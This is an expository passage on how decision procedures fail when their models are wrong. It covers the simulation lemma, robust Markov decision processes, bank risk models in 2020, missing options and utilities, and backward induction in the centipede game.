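Let ε be the total variation error, meaning that in every state the model puts at most a share ε of the next step's probability in the wrong place. (It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modeled probabilities.) Write P and V for the true probabilities and the policy's true value, and P̂ and V̂ for those in the model. If the rewards are right, subtracting one value equation from the other gives

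V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′|s) × [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] × V̂(s′)

The first sum is the error in value from the next step onward. If Δ is the largest error in any state, this part is at most γΔ. The second sum is the effect of misplacing probability now. With rewards between 0 and 1, no state is worth less than 0 or more than 1/(1 − γ), so moving a share ε between states changes the average by at most ε/(1 − γ). Hence Δ is at most γΔ + γε/(1 − γ), and solving for Δ gives

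Δ ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with repeated choice, call this the simulation lemma. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the effect of transition errors grows with the square of the effective horizon. Errors in the rewards have a smaller effect. If every reward is off by at most ε, the value is off by at most ε/(1 − γ).

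For example, suppose a pump earns 1 unit a day while it runs, and γ is 0.99. The designer listed the state "broken for good", with a reward of 0, but she gave the move to it a probability of 0 because no pump in her records had ever broken. The pump's value in her model is 100. Then the water turns gritty, and the pump now has a 1 percent chance of breaking each day. Its true value now satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, which gives about 50. An error of one percentage point in one probability has made the model's value about twice the true value.

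The loss is so large because discounting by 0.99 has the same effect on the value as a 1 percent chance each day that all rewards stop forever. The grit adds a second such chance, which roughly doubles the rate at which future rewards lose value, but the figure in the model is still 100. The pump has a 60 percent chance of surviving the first 50 days in gritty water, so the designer may not learn of the change for some time.

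The bound allows a loss of 99 here, twice the actual one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the slack to the derivation above, which counts a fresh share ε of misplaced probability at every step. Over a long horizon this adds up to more probability than there is. They instead follow the probability that the true process and the model still have in common, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε) to the power t. With correct rewards, the largest possible error is then

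1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

Nobody can improve on this formula, because Lobel and Parr give an example with exactly this error, and the pump is a case of it. The table below shows how a 1 percent daily chance of breakdown affects the pump at different discount factors.

| Discount factor | Value before | Value after | Share lost | Loss allowed by the older bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 8% | 0.9 |
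| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 91% | 9,990 |

The older bound is accurate for short horizons but useless for long ones, where it allows a loss of 9,990 on a pump worth only 1,000. The exact figures are still alarming. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's work that further improvement has to come from how a program learns its model, because sharper analysis of the error can add little.

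All of these are worst cases. The damage depends on whether the process recovers as well as on ε, so the same small error can be ruinous in one process and harmless in another. Suppose the grit has a 1 percent chance each day of stopping the pump for a single day before it runs again. The model's error is just as large, but the value falls only from 100 to 99.

### Why optimizing can make matters worse

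So far, the pump has had only one policy. A classical decision procedure also uses its model to choose among policies. It picks the one with the highest value in the model, which may well be the one whose value the model overstates most.

Suppose the pump can also run at reduced speed, which earns 0.8 a day, and grit breaks only pumps that run at full speed. In the model, full speed is worth 100 and reduced speed 80, so the procedure chooses full speed. In gritty water, full speed is worth 50 and reduced speed is still worth 80. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from planning with a wrong model is at most twice the largest error in the value of a fixed policy. The factor is two because the model's estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and also too low for the best one.

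Control engineers ran into a more extreme version of this. An automatic controller keeps a physical system, such as an aircraft, close to a desired condition. In the "linear-quadratic-Gaussian" problem, the system responds in proportion to its current condition and the control signal. The disturbances and measurement errors are random with a bell-shaped distribution, and the penalty rises with the square of the deviations and of the control effort. The optimal controller combines a filter, which estimates the system's condition from noisy measurements, with a feedback rule that acts on the estimate. It can be derived exactly, and it minimizes the expected penalty as long as the model is right.

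A stability margin is the amount by which the real system can differ from the model before the controlled system becomes unstable, so that deviations grow instead of dying out. The gain margin is how much stronger or weaker the system's response to the control signal can be, and the phase margin is how much the response can lag. Engineers knew that optimal controllers have generous margins if they can measure the system's entire condition directly. The response can then be half as strong as in the model or any amount stronger, or it can lag by up to 60 degrees (a sixth of a cycle). The control engineer John C. Doyle (a different person from Jon Doyle, who worked on qualitative decision theory) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978) that no margins are guaranteed when the controller has to estimate the condition.

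His proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one control signal and one measurement. The designer sets q, the cost of deviations relative to control effort, and σ, the intensity of the disturbances. Two quantities then fix the optimal controller: f = 2 + √(4 + q) for the feedback rule and d = 2 + √(4 + σ) for the filter. Suppose the real system responds m times as strongly as the one in the model. The controlled system is unstable whenever

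m > 1 + 1/(d × f)

With q and σ both equal to 1, a response 6 percent too strong is enough to make the system unstable. With both at 100 it takes 0.7 percent, and with both at 10,000 about 0.01 percent. Raising q and σ further can make the margin as small as one likes, even though each controller is optimal for its own model. In all these cases the model includes every variable, and only one number is slightly wrong.

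Doyle noted that engineers had often made such adjustments believing they improved robustness. He also noted that the margins can vanish for systems that are stable without any controller. Many optimal controllers have adequate margins, but his result means that optimality does not guarantee a margin, so engineers have to test each design. He suggested designing the filter as if there were extra noise in the system. The controller is then no longer optimal for the model, but it may tolerate more error in the model.

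### Planning for the worst model in a set

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002; journal version 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) turned the idea of giving up some performance on paper into a general method for Markov decision processes. For each state s and action a, the designer specifies a set of candidate transition probabilities, P(s, a), instead of a single estimate. The procedure then looks for the policy that does best if the worst candidates turn out to be true.

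The ordinary recursion for the best policy is

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

and the robust one is

V(s) = max over a of ( min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] )

Here the reward r may also depend on the next state s′. The program starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats this with the results as the new guess. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the values converge to the only solution.

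If the pump's designer allows for a daily breakdown chance of 0 to 1 percent at full speed, running at that speed has a worst-case value of 50. Reduced speed has a value of 80, so the robust policy runs the pump slowly. Compared with full speed, this gains 30 if the water turns gritty and loses 20 if it stays clean.

The method disregards how likely grit is. It chooses reduced speed whenever the set includes a daily chance of breakdown above about 0.25 percent, even if the designer considers this very improbable. If she had to commit to one speed in advance, and expected either clean water or a 1 percent chance of breakdown, ordinary expected utility would favor full speed unless grit were at least 40 percent likely. She could reply that she has no basis for such a figure, in which case the classical calculation would just hide her guess inside the probabilities. That is a good reason to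 use a set, but she still has to decide how far the set extends, and the choice of speed depends on it. (Info-gap theory reverses the calculation and asks how wrong the model can be before a policy becomes unacceptable.)

Iyengar compared robust and ordinary policies on randomly generated problems in which the decision maker chooses when to stop a process. The sets of probabilities were confidence regions, which are ranges that fit past data reasonably well. At a confidence level of 95 percent, the robust policies earned roughly 15 percent less than the ordinary ones when the estimated probabilities were right, but more than two and a half times as much when the worst probabilities in the set were right. Iyengar suggests that the 15 percent loss is small because the two kinds of policy differ in only a few critical states. These results come from three simulation runs, which he calls preliminary,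 and the loss can be larger when one choice matters all the time, as in the pump example.

In *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong tested the method on a simulated flight of 360 nautical miles with a possible storm in its path. The method was worth trying because about three quarters of the storm warnings in use at the time were false alarms, and forecasts predicted only 28 percent of storms. The traditional practice of flying around the whole area delayed the flight by 51.5 percent. An ordinary Markov decision process, which heads toward the storm and turns aside if it is still there, cut the delay to 8 percent if the storm probabilities were exactly right. When the probabilities contained errors, the delay was at least 25 percent, and the robust plan had almost 10 percent less delay than the ordinary one.

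The ordinary plan got much worse when its probabilities were wrong, but it was still about twice as good as the traditional practice. The flight resembles the pump that restarts after a day, because after a wrong guess about a storm the aircraft can turn and lose only time.

The extra computation is usually manageable. Planning the flight took 8.3 seconds instead of 3.8. In Iyengar's tests, the robust calculation took about twice as long as the ordinary one with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

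### Changes outside the set

Nilim and El Ghaoui's shorter paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, describes the guarantee as covering arbitrary changes in the transition probabilities "within given sets". Suppose the designer guarded against grit, but the pump instead has a 1 percent daily chance of breakdown because reduced speed lets sediment settle in it. The robust policy is then worth 40, while full speed, which she would have chosen had she ignored the risk of change, would be worth 100.

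Designers usually build the sets from past observations. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, for example, uses them to derive a region that contains the unknown probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. This handles estimation error well, but only if the future resembles the past. Suppose the pump ran for 300 days in clean water without breaking. A pump with a 1 percent daily chance of breakdown would have only a 5 percent chance of lasting that long, so a designer who wants 95 percent confidence will leave that daily chance out of the set. More clean-water data would shrink the set further, so the method offers less protection against a change in conditions the longer they have stayed the same.

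The protection also depends on how the set is defined. One of Iyengar's sets contains every distribution whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the estimated one is below some limit. The divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to something the estimate puts at zero, so the set excludes it. The first pump's designer estimated the chance of breakdown at zero, so with this set the robust policy would also run the pump at full speed. Iyengar also considers a set that limits the total variation error, which would include distributions in which the pump can break down. So would the main set that Nilim and El Ghaoui propose, which takes the divergence in the opposite direction. However, none of these sets protects against a state missing from the list, because they contain only probabilities for listed states.

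The sets can also be too large, because the recursion relies on an assumption that Iyengar calls rectangularity. Under this assumption, the worst-case probabilities for each state and action can be chosen independently of the others. He gives the example of an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, says first whether it is green, and later names its color. The chance of red is one third. But the worst-case calculation can treat all 60 unknown balls as green at the first stage, which leaves a one-third chance that the ball is not green. At the second stage it can treat all 60 as blue, so that a ball that is not green has a one-third chance of being red. Multiplying the two gives a one-ninth chance of red, which is impossible for any single urn.

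Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, point out that such sets can make policies very conservative, but that the problem is computationally intractable for arbitrary sets. They propose an intermediate set, in which a few common factors drive the transitions in all states. This is often more realistic because one cause, such as gritty water, tends to shift many probabilities together, but the designer has to know what the common causes are.

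In *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich lists conservative planning as one possible response to a faulty model. Others are to update the model, or to mark parts of it as unreliable and find a plan that avoids them. Conservative planning is the only one of these that works before anyone notices a fault, but it reduces performance for as long as no fault appears.

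### Banks' risk models in March 2020

Banks that trade securities use models to estimate how much they could lose, usually measured as value-at-risk. Lazar and Zhang, in *Market Risk Measurement. Preliminary Lessons from the COVID-19 Crisis*, explain that if a bank's 10-day value-at-risk at 99 percent is $1 million, there is a 99 percent chance that it will lose no more than that over the next 10 trading days. Such a model lists losses of every size, but when the coronavirus pandemic hit the markets, the probabilities it gave to large losses were too low.

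Regulators check the models by comparing each day's result with a one-day value-at-risk, and they call a day when the loss exceeds it an exception. A correct model at 99 percent should produce two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. According to *IQ In Brief Trading Book Capital*, from ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, a bank with more than four exceptions in a year has to apply a higher multiplier to its capital calculation, which keeps rising with further exceptions. The bank must then fund more of its trading with its own money.

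A short burst of turbulence is enough to trigger this. If daily results follow a bell curve and their volatility suddenly triples, losses exceed the old threshold on about 22 percent of days. A single month then brings four or five exceptions, about as many as the rule tolerates in a year. (This is an illustration and not an estimate for any bank.)

On April 16, 2020, the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, temporarily lowered the qualitative multiplier, which supervisors set to compensate for the possibility that a bank underestimates the capital it needs. It did this to offset increases in the quantitative multiplier, which can rise when volatility has been higher than a bank's model predicted (ECB, 2020). The ECB wanted banks to keep making markets, which means staying ready to buy and sell. It also wanted to reduce procyclicality, the tendency of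 capital rules to tighten in a crisis and push banks to retreat when others need them. It promised to review the decision after six months on the basis of observed volatility. The announcement does not give the number of exceptions or the amount of capital involved.

American regulators similarly let certain banks keep using their multiplier from December 31, 2019, as RegReport's *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (2020) describes. They explained that finding the root cause of the recent exceptions might take more time.

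The cause matters because a count of exceptions cannot distinguish a badly built model from a well-built one in a changed market. Demanding more capital is sensible when one bank's model is bad, but when every bank's count rises in the same weeks, it makes them all cut back together. The rule prescribed the same response in both situations, and supervisors had to judge which one they were in. Their decision did not correct the models' probabilities. It reduced the capital banks had to hold while those models were understating the risk, which was reasonable if the turbulence was going to pass and dangerous if it was not.

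At an ISDA event in November 2020, a speaker named Wolicki said the exceptions "had nothing to do with deficiencies of the internal models" and came from unprecedented volatility. Other speakers agreed that the volatility had exposed procyclicality in the capital rules. When ISDA asked whether the regulators' relief had been adequate and timely, 45 percent of respondents said yes, and another 35 percent said it had been, but not consistently.

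The models were inaccurate in March, although the banks may have built them competently, as Wolicki says. Accurate models would not have produced so many exceptions. ISDA's members also had an interest in the milder diagnosis, because a finding that the models were deficient would have cost them capital. Lazar and Zhang note that value-at-risk had already turned out to underestimate risk in turbulent markets after the financial crisis of 2008. In 2019 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published revised rules that replace it with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. Unlike value-at-risk, which only marks where extreme losses begin, expected shortfall takes their size into account. But a bank still has to estimate expected shortfall from past data, and would underestimate it too if it used only calm years.

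## Options and values the model leaves out

Suppose the clinic's list of causes is complete and all its probabilities are right. A patient shows the usual pattern of findings, so he has a 0.69 probability of cancer, and the procedure selects surgery, which has an expected utility of 0.46. The clinic has just bought a scanner that distinguishes ulcers from cancers without error. If the doctors scanned him first, they could give drugs for an ulcer and operate for a cancer, and the expected utility would be 0.31 × 1 + 0.69 × 0.4, or 0.59. But nobody has added scanning to the table of options, so the procedure still selects surgery.

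Surgery is the better of the two listed options, and every number in the calculation is correct. A missing option is therefore harder to notice than a missing disease, which shows up when patients turn out to have something else. The clinic could follow this calculation for years, find cancer in 69 percent of the patients it operates on, as the model predicts, and never learn that it could have spared the other 31 percent an operation.

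### Where the options come from

Expected utility theory ranks the options the designer enters but has no method for finding them. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953), Herbert Simon lists what models of rational choice usually take as fixed and "not themselves the objects of rational calculation": the set of options, the relationships that determine the payoffs, and the preferences among payoffs. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), he adds that someone who starts without a list of options has to search for them, so a theory of her choices must include a theory of search. Psychologists have studied this stage separately. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* treats "act generation" as one of several mental processes that come before the decision.

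Searching for more options can itself be treated as an option, with its own costs and benefits. George Stigler analyzed buying a used car this way in 1961, and Simon had already done the same for selling a house. But Simon objects that the decision maker then has to estimate what further search will cost and what it will bring in. A house seller may manage this, because every offer is a sum of money and she knows roughly what houses sell for. The clinic's designer would have to estimate the value of tests and treatments she has not thought of.

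Simon proposed "satisficing" instead, which means setting an aspiration level and searching until some option reaches it. In his 1953 version, a person considers only some of the available options and widens the set if none is satisfactory. Suppose the clinic aspires to an expected utility of 0.5. For a patient with the suspicious findings, neither surgery at 0.46 nor drugs at 0.31 is good enough, so somebody starts looking for a third option and may think of the scanner. This rule needs no estimate of what the search will find, but it depends heavily on the aspiration level. At 0.45, surgery would be good enough and the search would never start. Simon also lets aspirations fall when satisfactory options are hard to find, so a clinic that had trouble finding a third option might still settle for surgery.

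### Exploring for missing actions

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, worked out when a decision maker can find the missing options by exploring. They start from a Markov decision process, the model of repeated choice used for the pump, and assume that she is unaware of some of its actions. Unlisted states worry them less, because in such a process she can see which state she is in once she gets there. (The clinic has no such luck, since it sees findings and not diseases.)

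Their decision maker is better off than the designer who never thought of painkillers, because she knows that she may be missing something. She can take a special "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. The discovery probability D(j, t) is the probability that try t succeeds if j actions remain undiscovered and all earlier tries failed. If she is looking for the power button on a phone, she rules out one spot after another, so her chances rise with each failure. If she is testing random combinations of moves in a video game, her chances stay the same. If she is looking for a mathematical proof, her chances fall, because each failure makes it more likely that no proof exists.

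In one example, the decision maker has a known action that earns r₁ at every step. She also knows that there is exactly one other action and that it earns more, r₂. She lacks only the action itself, much as a mathematician may know what a proof would be worth without having one. The discovery probability is 1/(t + 1)², so the first try succeeds with a probability of 1/4, the second with 1/9 and the third with 1/16. The probability that the first t tries all fail is

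(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²)

Since 1 − 1/(k + 1)² equals k/(k + 1) × (k + 2)/(k + 1), this is the same as

(1/2 × 3/2) × (2/3 × 4/3) × … × (t/(t + 1) × (t + 2)/(t + 1))

All but the first and last terms cancel, which leaves (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)). This is 0.75 after one try, 0.55 after ten and 0.505 after a hundred. The chance that she has not found the better action stays above one half however long she explores, so her expected reward per step cannot exceed the midpoint between r₁ and r₂.

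Halpern and colleagues generalize this. They say that a decision maker can learn to play near-optimally if, for any margin and any level of confidence short of certainty, her average reward eventually comes within that margin of the best possible with that confidence. Unless some try is certain to succeed, she can learn this only if the sum

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …

grows without limit. The sum uses j = 1 because the best action may be the last one she finds. Each failed try multiplies the probability of still missing that action by 1 − D, which is at most e to the power −D. The probability after many tries is therefore at most e to the power of minus the sum, and it goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, as in the example, where it is about 0.64, the factors approach 1 so quickly that their product never gets close to zero. It doesn't help her to know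 how many actions are missing or how large the highest reward is.

A sum can also grow without limit but very slowly. The table shows how many tries it takes to have a given probability of finding the last missing action.

| Chance of success on try t | Chance that t tries all fail | Tries for 90% | Tries for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 to the power t | 230 | 459 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1/(t + 1) | 9 | 99 |
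| about 1/(t × ln t) for large t | 1/(1 + ln(t + 1)) | about 8,100 | about 10⁴³ |
| 1/(t + 1)² | (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)) | never | never |

If the chance is 1/(t + 1), the sum grows like the logarithm of the number of tries. Halpern and colleagues show that this is just fast enough for learning in polynomial time, where the time grows no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the number of actions and the required reliability. If the chance is about 1/(t × ln t), the sum grows only like the logarithm of a logarithm, and learning takes exponential time. They conclude that when a robot would need exponential time, its designer must have human engineers create the actions instead of relying on automatic discovery.

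Their algorithm URMAX learns whenever learning is possible. It builds on an older algorithm that assumes every insufficiently tested action leads to the highest possible reward, which leads it to test them all. URMAX treats exploring the same way, but stops exploring in a state once the discovery probabilities of its tries there add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With ten states, a δ of 5 percent and a constant discovery probability of 0.01, this takes 669 tries per state. URMAX doesn't need to be given the number of states or actions, because it starts with low guesses and keeps raising them. However, it has no way to detect when the guesses are high enough, so it has to run forever.

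URMAX needs D, which Halpern and colleagues describe as the decision maker's subjective probability of discovering another option. It therefore faces Simon's objection that nobody can estimate the returns to search in a complicated situation. A decision maker who tests random combinations from a finite set can calculate D. But the clinic's designer has no obvious way to estimate her chances of thinking of another treatment, and a hundred failures in a row may mean either that the search is hopeless or that nothing is left to find.

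*MDPs with Unawareness* (2010), a longer version of the paper, contains a case in which this ambiguity can leave the decision maker with far less than the best reward. The actions earn 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown maximum. When j actions are undiscovered, the chance of finding one on try t, D(j, t), is 1/(t + j), so t tries all fail with probability j/(t + j). If she knows that there are at most 100 actions, 1,900 tries give her at least a 95 percent chance of finding a new one if any remain. Without such a limit, there could be nine times as many undiscovered actions as tries she has made. In that case, she had a 90 percent chance of finding nothing, and her best reward so far may be a tenth of what is available. The case is unusual because new actions are harder to find when more of them are missing, whereas the paper's main theorems assume the opposite.

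### A robot that learns to walk

Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, tried the method on a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joint motors, which had to get from the center of an arena to its edge. An action was a sequence of four positions for the six most important leg joints. With three settings per joint, there are 282 billion such actions, and most of them make the robot fall over. The designer can list them all, so "unaware" here means the robot does not know which ones are useful.

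Testing actions at random gives a constant discovery probability, which is more than enough for learning in polynomial time. But if only one of the 282 billion possible actions were useful, finding it with 90 percent probability would take about 650 billion tries. Rong and colleagues prove that a teacher can remove this obstacle by keeping the discovery probability above some fixed level. The learning time then depends on the number of useful actions instead of the number of possible ones.

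Rong and colleagues ran each version of the program once, for 24 hours. With three settings per joint, random search found 89 useful actions, and its best gait covered 6.8 centimeters per action. With hints from a human expert, the program found 180 useful actions and covered 8.4 centimeters. The expert told it roughly how human legs move, how to stand up, and that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. The expert also recommended finer settings for the ankles, which raised the number of possible actions to 6.6 trillion. One run per version is too few to say how much the hints helped. Rong and colleagues also report that the robot did worse with bad hints than with random search.

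The engineers therefore did not have to supply the actions themselves, as long as they could supply good hints. (Other researchers have had an expert reveal missing actions while the program is learning.) Leaving some of the search to the program helped, because the best gait was a backward walk, which an engineer listing ways to walk could easily have left out. But the robot could fall over any number of times in simulation, whereas a clinic can't look for new treatments by trying random ones on its patients.

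### Outcomes without utilities

Suppose a new drug cures ulcers but permanently dulls the patient's sense of taste. The clinic's table has no utility for this outcome, and the existing utilities do not determine it, because a person can satisfy Savage's axioms whether she considers the loss trivial or dreadful. To find the utility, somebody has to notice that the outcome is new and ask the patient to compare lotteries, using von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. This works even for an outcome better than any on the old scale. If the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the old best has a utility of 1, a patient who is indifferent between the old best and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of the new outcome and a 20 percent chance of the worst gives the new outcome a utility of 1.25.

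Utilities can also become wrong for outcomes already in the model. Simon notes that the classical model requires the decision maker to be certain how she will evaluate the consequences, both now and in the future. The man who told his financial planner that he wanted to retire at 60 had no such certainty. He was restless at work, worried about his health and less willing to take financial risks than he used to be. The planner described several ways to retire at 60, and he was unhappy with all of them. He had no real reason for choosing 60, and he had good reasons to keep his salary and benefits. She also told him that many early retirees are restless and dissatisfied. He put the question off for at least five years and resolved to enjoy his work more in the meantime.

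A procedure that applied his stated goal literally might have given retiring at 60 a utility of 1 and everything else a utility of 0. *Formulation of Tradeoffs in Planning Under Uncertainty* (Wellman, 1988) considers all-or-nothing goals inadequate when a plan may achieve an objective only partly or with some uncertainty. With these utilities, a plan with a 60 percent chance of retiring at exactly 60 and a 40 percent chance of never retiring has a higher expected utility than one that guarantees retirement at 61. A separate utility for each retirement age would fix this but still leave out why he wanted to retire.

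When the planner told the man about early retirees, she corrected his beliefs about how to get the contentment and security he had always wanted. A defender of the classical view could fairly describe this as updating by Bayes' rule, with no change in his basic values. But that calculation would need a model that includes contentment and the probability that each retirement date will bring it. The man arrived with only a date, and the planner had to ask about the rest.

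People often use a substitute goal when they cannot connect their real one to particular actions. In the 1930s, Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department managed together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the program's purpose but kept disagreeing about whether to spend money on maintenance or on play supervision. Neither could measure how much each activity contributed to that purpose. The public works administrator therefore thought of a playground as a green space to look after, and the recreation administrator as a place where children play with adult guidance. Either goal can stop serving the program's purpose when circumstances change. For example, if the children move away, a procedure that maximizes hours of supervision will still assign supervisors to an empty playground.

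### Building utilities from attributes

Decision analysts can often avoid assigning a new utility by hand. In multiattribute utility theory, they score each outcome on several attributes and combine the scores. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

u(x) = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the outcome's level on attribute i, uᵢ turns that level into a score between 0 and 1, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose the clinic weights cure at 0.7, freedom from pain at 0.2 and quick recovery at 0.1. A new treatment that scores 1 on cure and quick recovery but 0.5 on freedom from pain has a utility of 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9. The clinic can calculate this without asking anyone, even if no earlier treatment had the same combination of effects.

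This works well when a new outcome is a new mixture of familiar things, which is probably the usual case. It fails for the drug that dulls the sense of taste, because taste is not one of the attributes. If the drug works quickly and painlessly, it gets a perfect 1. A missing entry in a table of utilities would at least have stopped the program, but the formula produces a number with no warning that anything is missing.

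The sum also assumes that the value of each attribute is independent of the others. Suppose the financial planner had scored the man's plans on income, health and free time. A free year is worth more to him if he is well enough to travel than if he is bedridden, but the sum adds the same amount for it in both cases. An analyst who sees this can use a formula that lets the attributes interact. But if he has always been healthy, the sum may have worked for every case she considered. Similarly, a weight of 0.1 for quick recovery may be right when recovery takes between one and eight weeks, but there is little reason to trust it for a treatment that takes a year.

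More general preferences apply to more situations but give less guidance. Someone who moves to a new town cannot keep going to her favorite shops, but a preference for short drives over low prices will still help her choose new ones. The goal of leading a good life applies in every town, but it won't help her decide where to buy groceries.

The direction of a preference seems to carry over better than its strength. Wellman notes that disease is bad for patients of all ages and sizes, but how bad often depends on the patient. His program, SUDO-PLANNER, uses such qualitative knowledge to rule out plainly inferior strategies, such as operating only if a test suggests that surgery will not work, and leaves tradeoffs to another method. A clinic that knew only the direction of its patients' preferences could reject a drug that is worse than the old one in every respect, but it would still have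 to ask a patient whether a better chance of a cure is worth losing his sense of taste.

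## Other players who act outside the model

Suppose some of the surgeons who refer patients to the clinic earn a fee for each operation. They learn which pattern of findings makes the procedure select surgery, and they start to report that pattern for 1 percent of their ulcer patients instead of 0.1 percent. The probability of cancer in their patients with this pattern falls from 0.69 to 0.18, but the procedure still uses 0.69 and selects surgery.

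People have aims of their own and, unlike the water that turned gritty in the pump example, may change what they do because of how the procedure decides. To foresee this, the designer has to model their reasoning, including their reasoning about the procedure. Game theory, the study of choices that depend on one another, usually does so by assuming that the other players are rational, meaning that they maximize expected utility too. Such a model gives probability zero to any move that a rational player would not make, even though people sometimes make such moves.

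### Backward induction in the centipede game

The standard example is the centipede game, from Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981). The four-move version here uses the payoffs from Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998). Ann and Bob take turns, and on each turn the player can either take, which ends the game, or pass.

| If play ends with | Ann gets | Bob gets |
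|---|---|---|
| Ann taking at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob taking at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann taking at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob taking at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody taking | 6 | 5 |

Backward induction solves the game starting from the last move. At move 4, Bob gets 6 by taking and 5 by passing, so he takes. At move 3, Ann therefore gets 4 by taking and 3 by passing, so she takes. By the same reasoning, Bob prefers 4 to 3 at move 2, and Ann prefers 2 to 1 at move 1. Ann therefore takes at once, leaving her with 2 and Bob with 1, when they could have had 6 and 5.

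This argument requires both players to be rational and to have certain expectations about each other. Ann has to expect Bob to take at move 2. He does that only if he expects her to take at move 3, and she does that only if she expects him to take at move 4. Game theorists usually ensure these expectations by assuming common knowledge of rationality, which means that both players are rational, both know it, both know that they know it, and so on.

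### After the first unexpected move

Now suppose Ann passes at move 1. Bob had planned to take at move 2 because he expected a rational Ann to take at move 3, but he had also expected a rational Ann to take at move 1. If he passes, he gets 3 when she takes next and 6 when she passes again, so passing is better than taking if the probability that she passes again is above one third. He needs that probability conditional on a move he had given probability zero, so he cannot calculate it with Bayes' rule, as with the "impossible" blood reading.

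According to *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999), Bob might doubt that Ann is rational, that she believes he is rational, or that she believes he believes she is. Pacuit and Roy point out that rationality is no longer common knowledge in any of these cases. In *Common Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information*, Reny (1989) argues that in a large class of games, rationality cannot be common knowledge throughout the game.

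Bob's confusion also matters to Ann before she moves. If she thinks he is more than one-third likely to respond to a pass by passing, then her expected payoff from passing and taking at move 3 is higher than the 2 she can take now. Her surprising move may therefore have been rational. Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, argues that a player can rationally depart from backward induction even if everyone believes in everyone's rationality at the start.

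In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge*, Binmore attributes the problem to how players are modeled. A rational player stays on the predicted path because of what she expects would happen if she left it. But leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence of irrationality when they respond. A usable model of a player therefore has to cover irrational behavior too.

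Aumann defends the classical conclusion with a proof that makes no assumption about choices at moves nobody reaches. The proof assumes it is common knowledge at the start that each player will choose rationally at every move that play reaches. Suppose the latest move that play could reach under this assumption is move 3. Then Bob knows at move 2 that Ann will take at move 3 and leave him with 3. Taking at move 2 would give him 4, so a rational Bob would take, and play could not reach move 3. The same argument rules out every move except the first.

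The proof looks sound, but it doesn't help Bob much once Ann has passed, because her pass shows him that the assumption was false. Aumann had also proved a more general theorem about backward induction, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker had proved the opposite. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, shows that both were right, because they interpreted "if the player were to reach this move" differently. Dekel and Gul (2006), in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, trace the paradox to a general mistake. A player who considers deviating cannot expect the assumptions about her own behavior to still hold if she does. In a game with several moves, another player then sees the deviation and has to interpret it.

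### Trembles and sequential equilibrium

Bob can explain Ann's move as a slip. Suppose each player has a small probability ε of making the wrong move at each turn, independently of earlier turns. The chance that Ann will slip again is then only ε, so Bob takes as planned unless ε is above about one third.

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson used vanishing trembles to define what players believe after a move of probability zero. Their sequential equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and, at every point where someone moves, that player's beliefs about what has happened. Each strategy must be the best from every point onward, given those beliefs and the other strategies. To find the beliefs, one gives every move a positive probability, applies Bayes' rule, and lets the probabilities of the unplanned moves shrink to zero.

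For example, suppose a referring doctor has seen a scan and knows which disease the patient has. The clinic's model assumes that he always books an ordinary appointment, but he books an urgent one. If he does this with probability ε for an ulcer and kε for cancer, then before any examination

P(cancer | urgent) = 0.1 × kε / (0.9 × ε + 0.1 × kε) = k / (9 + k)

The ε cancels, so the designer has a well-defined belief after the "impossible" booking, even in the limit. But that belief is 0.1 if k is 1, 0.5 if k is 9 and 0.92 if k is 100, and the requirement on beliefs allows any of these, so she has to say which slips are more likely than others.

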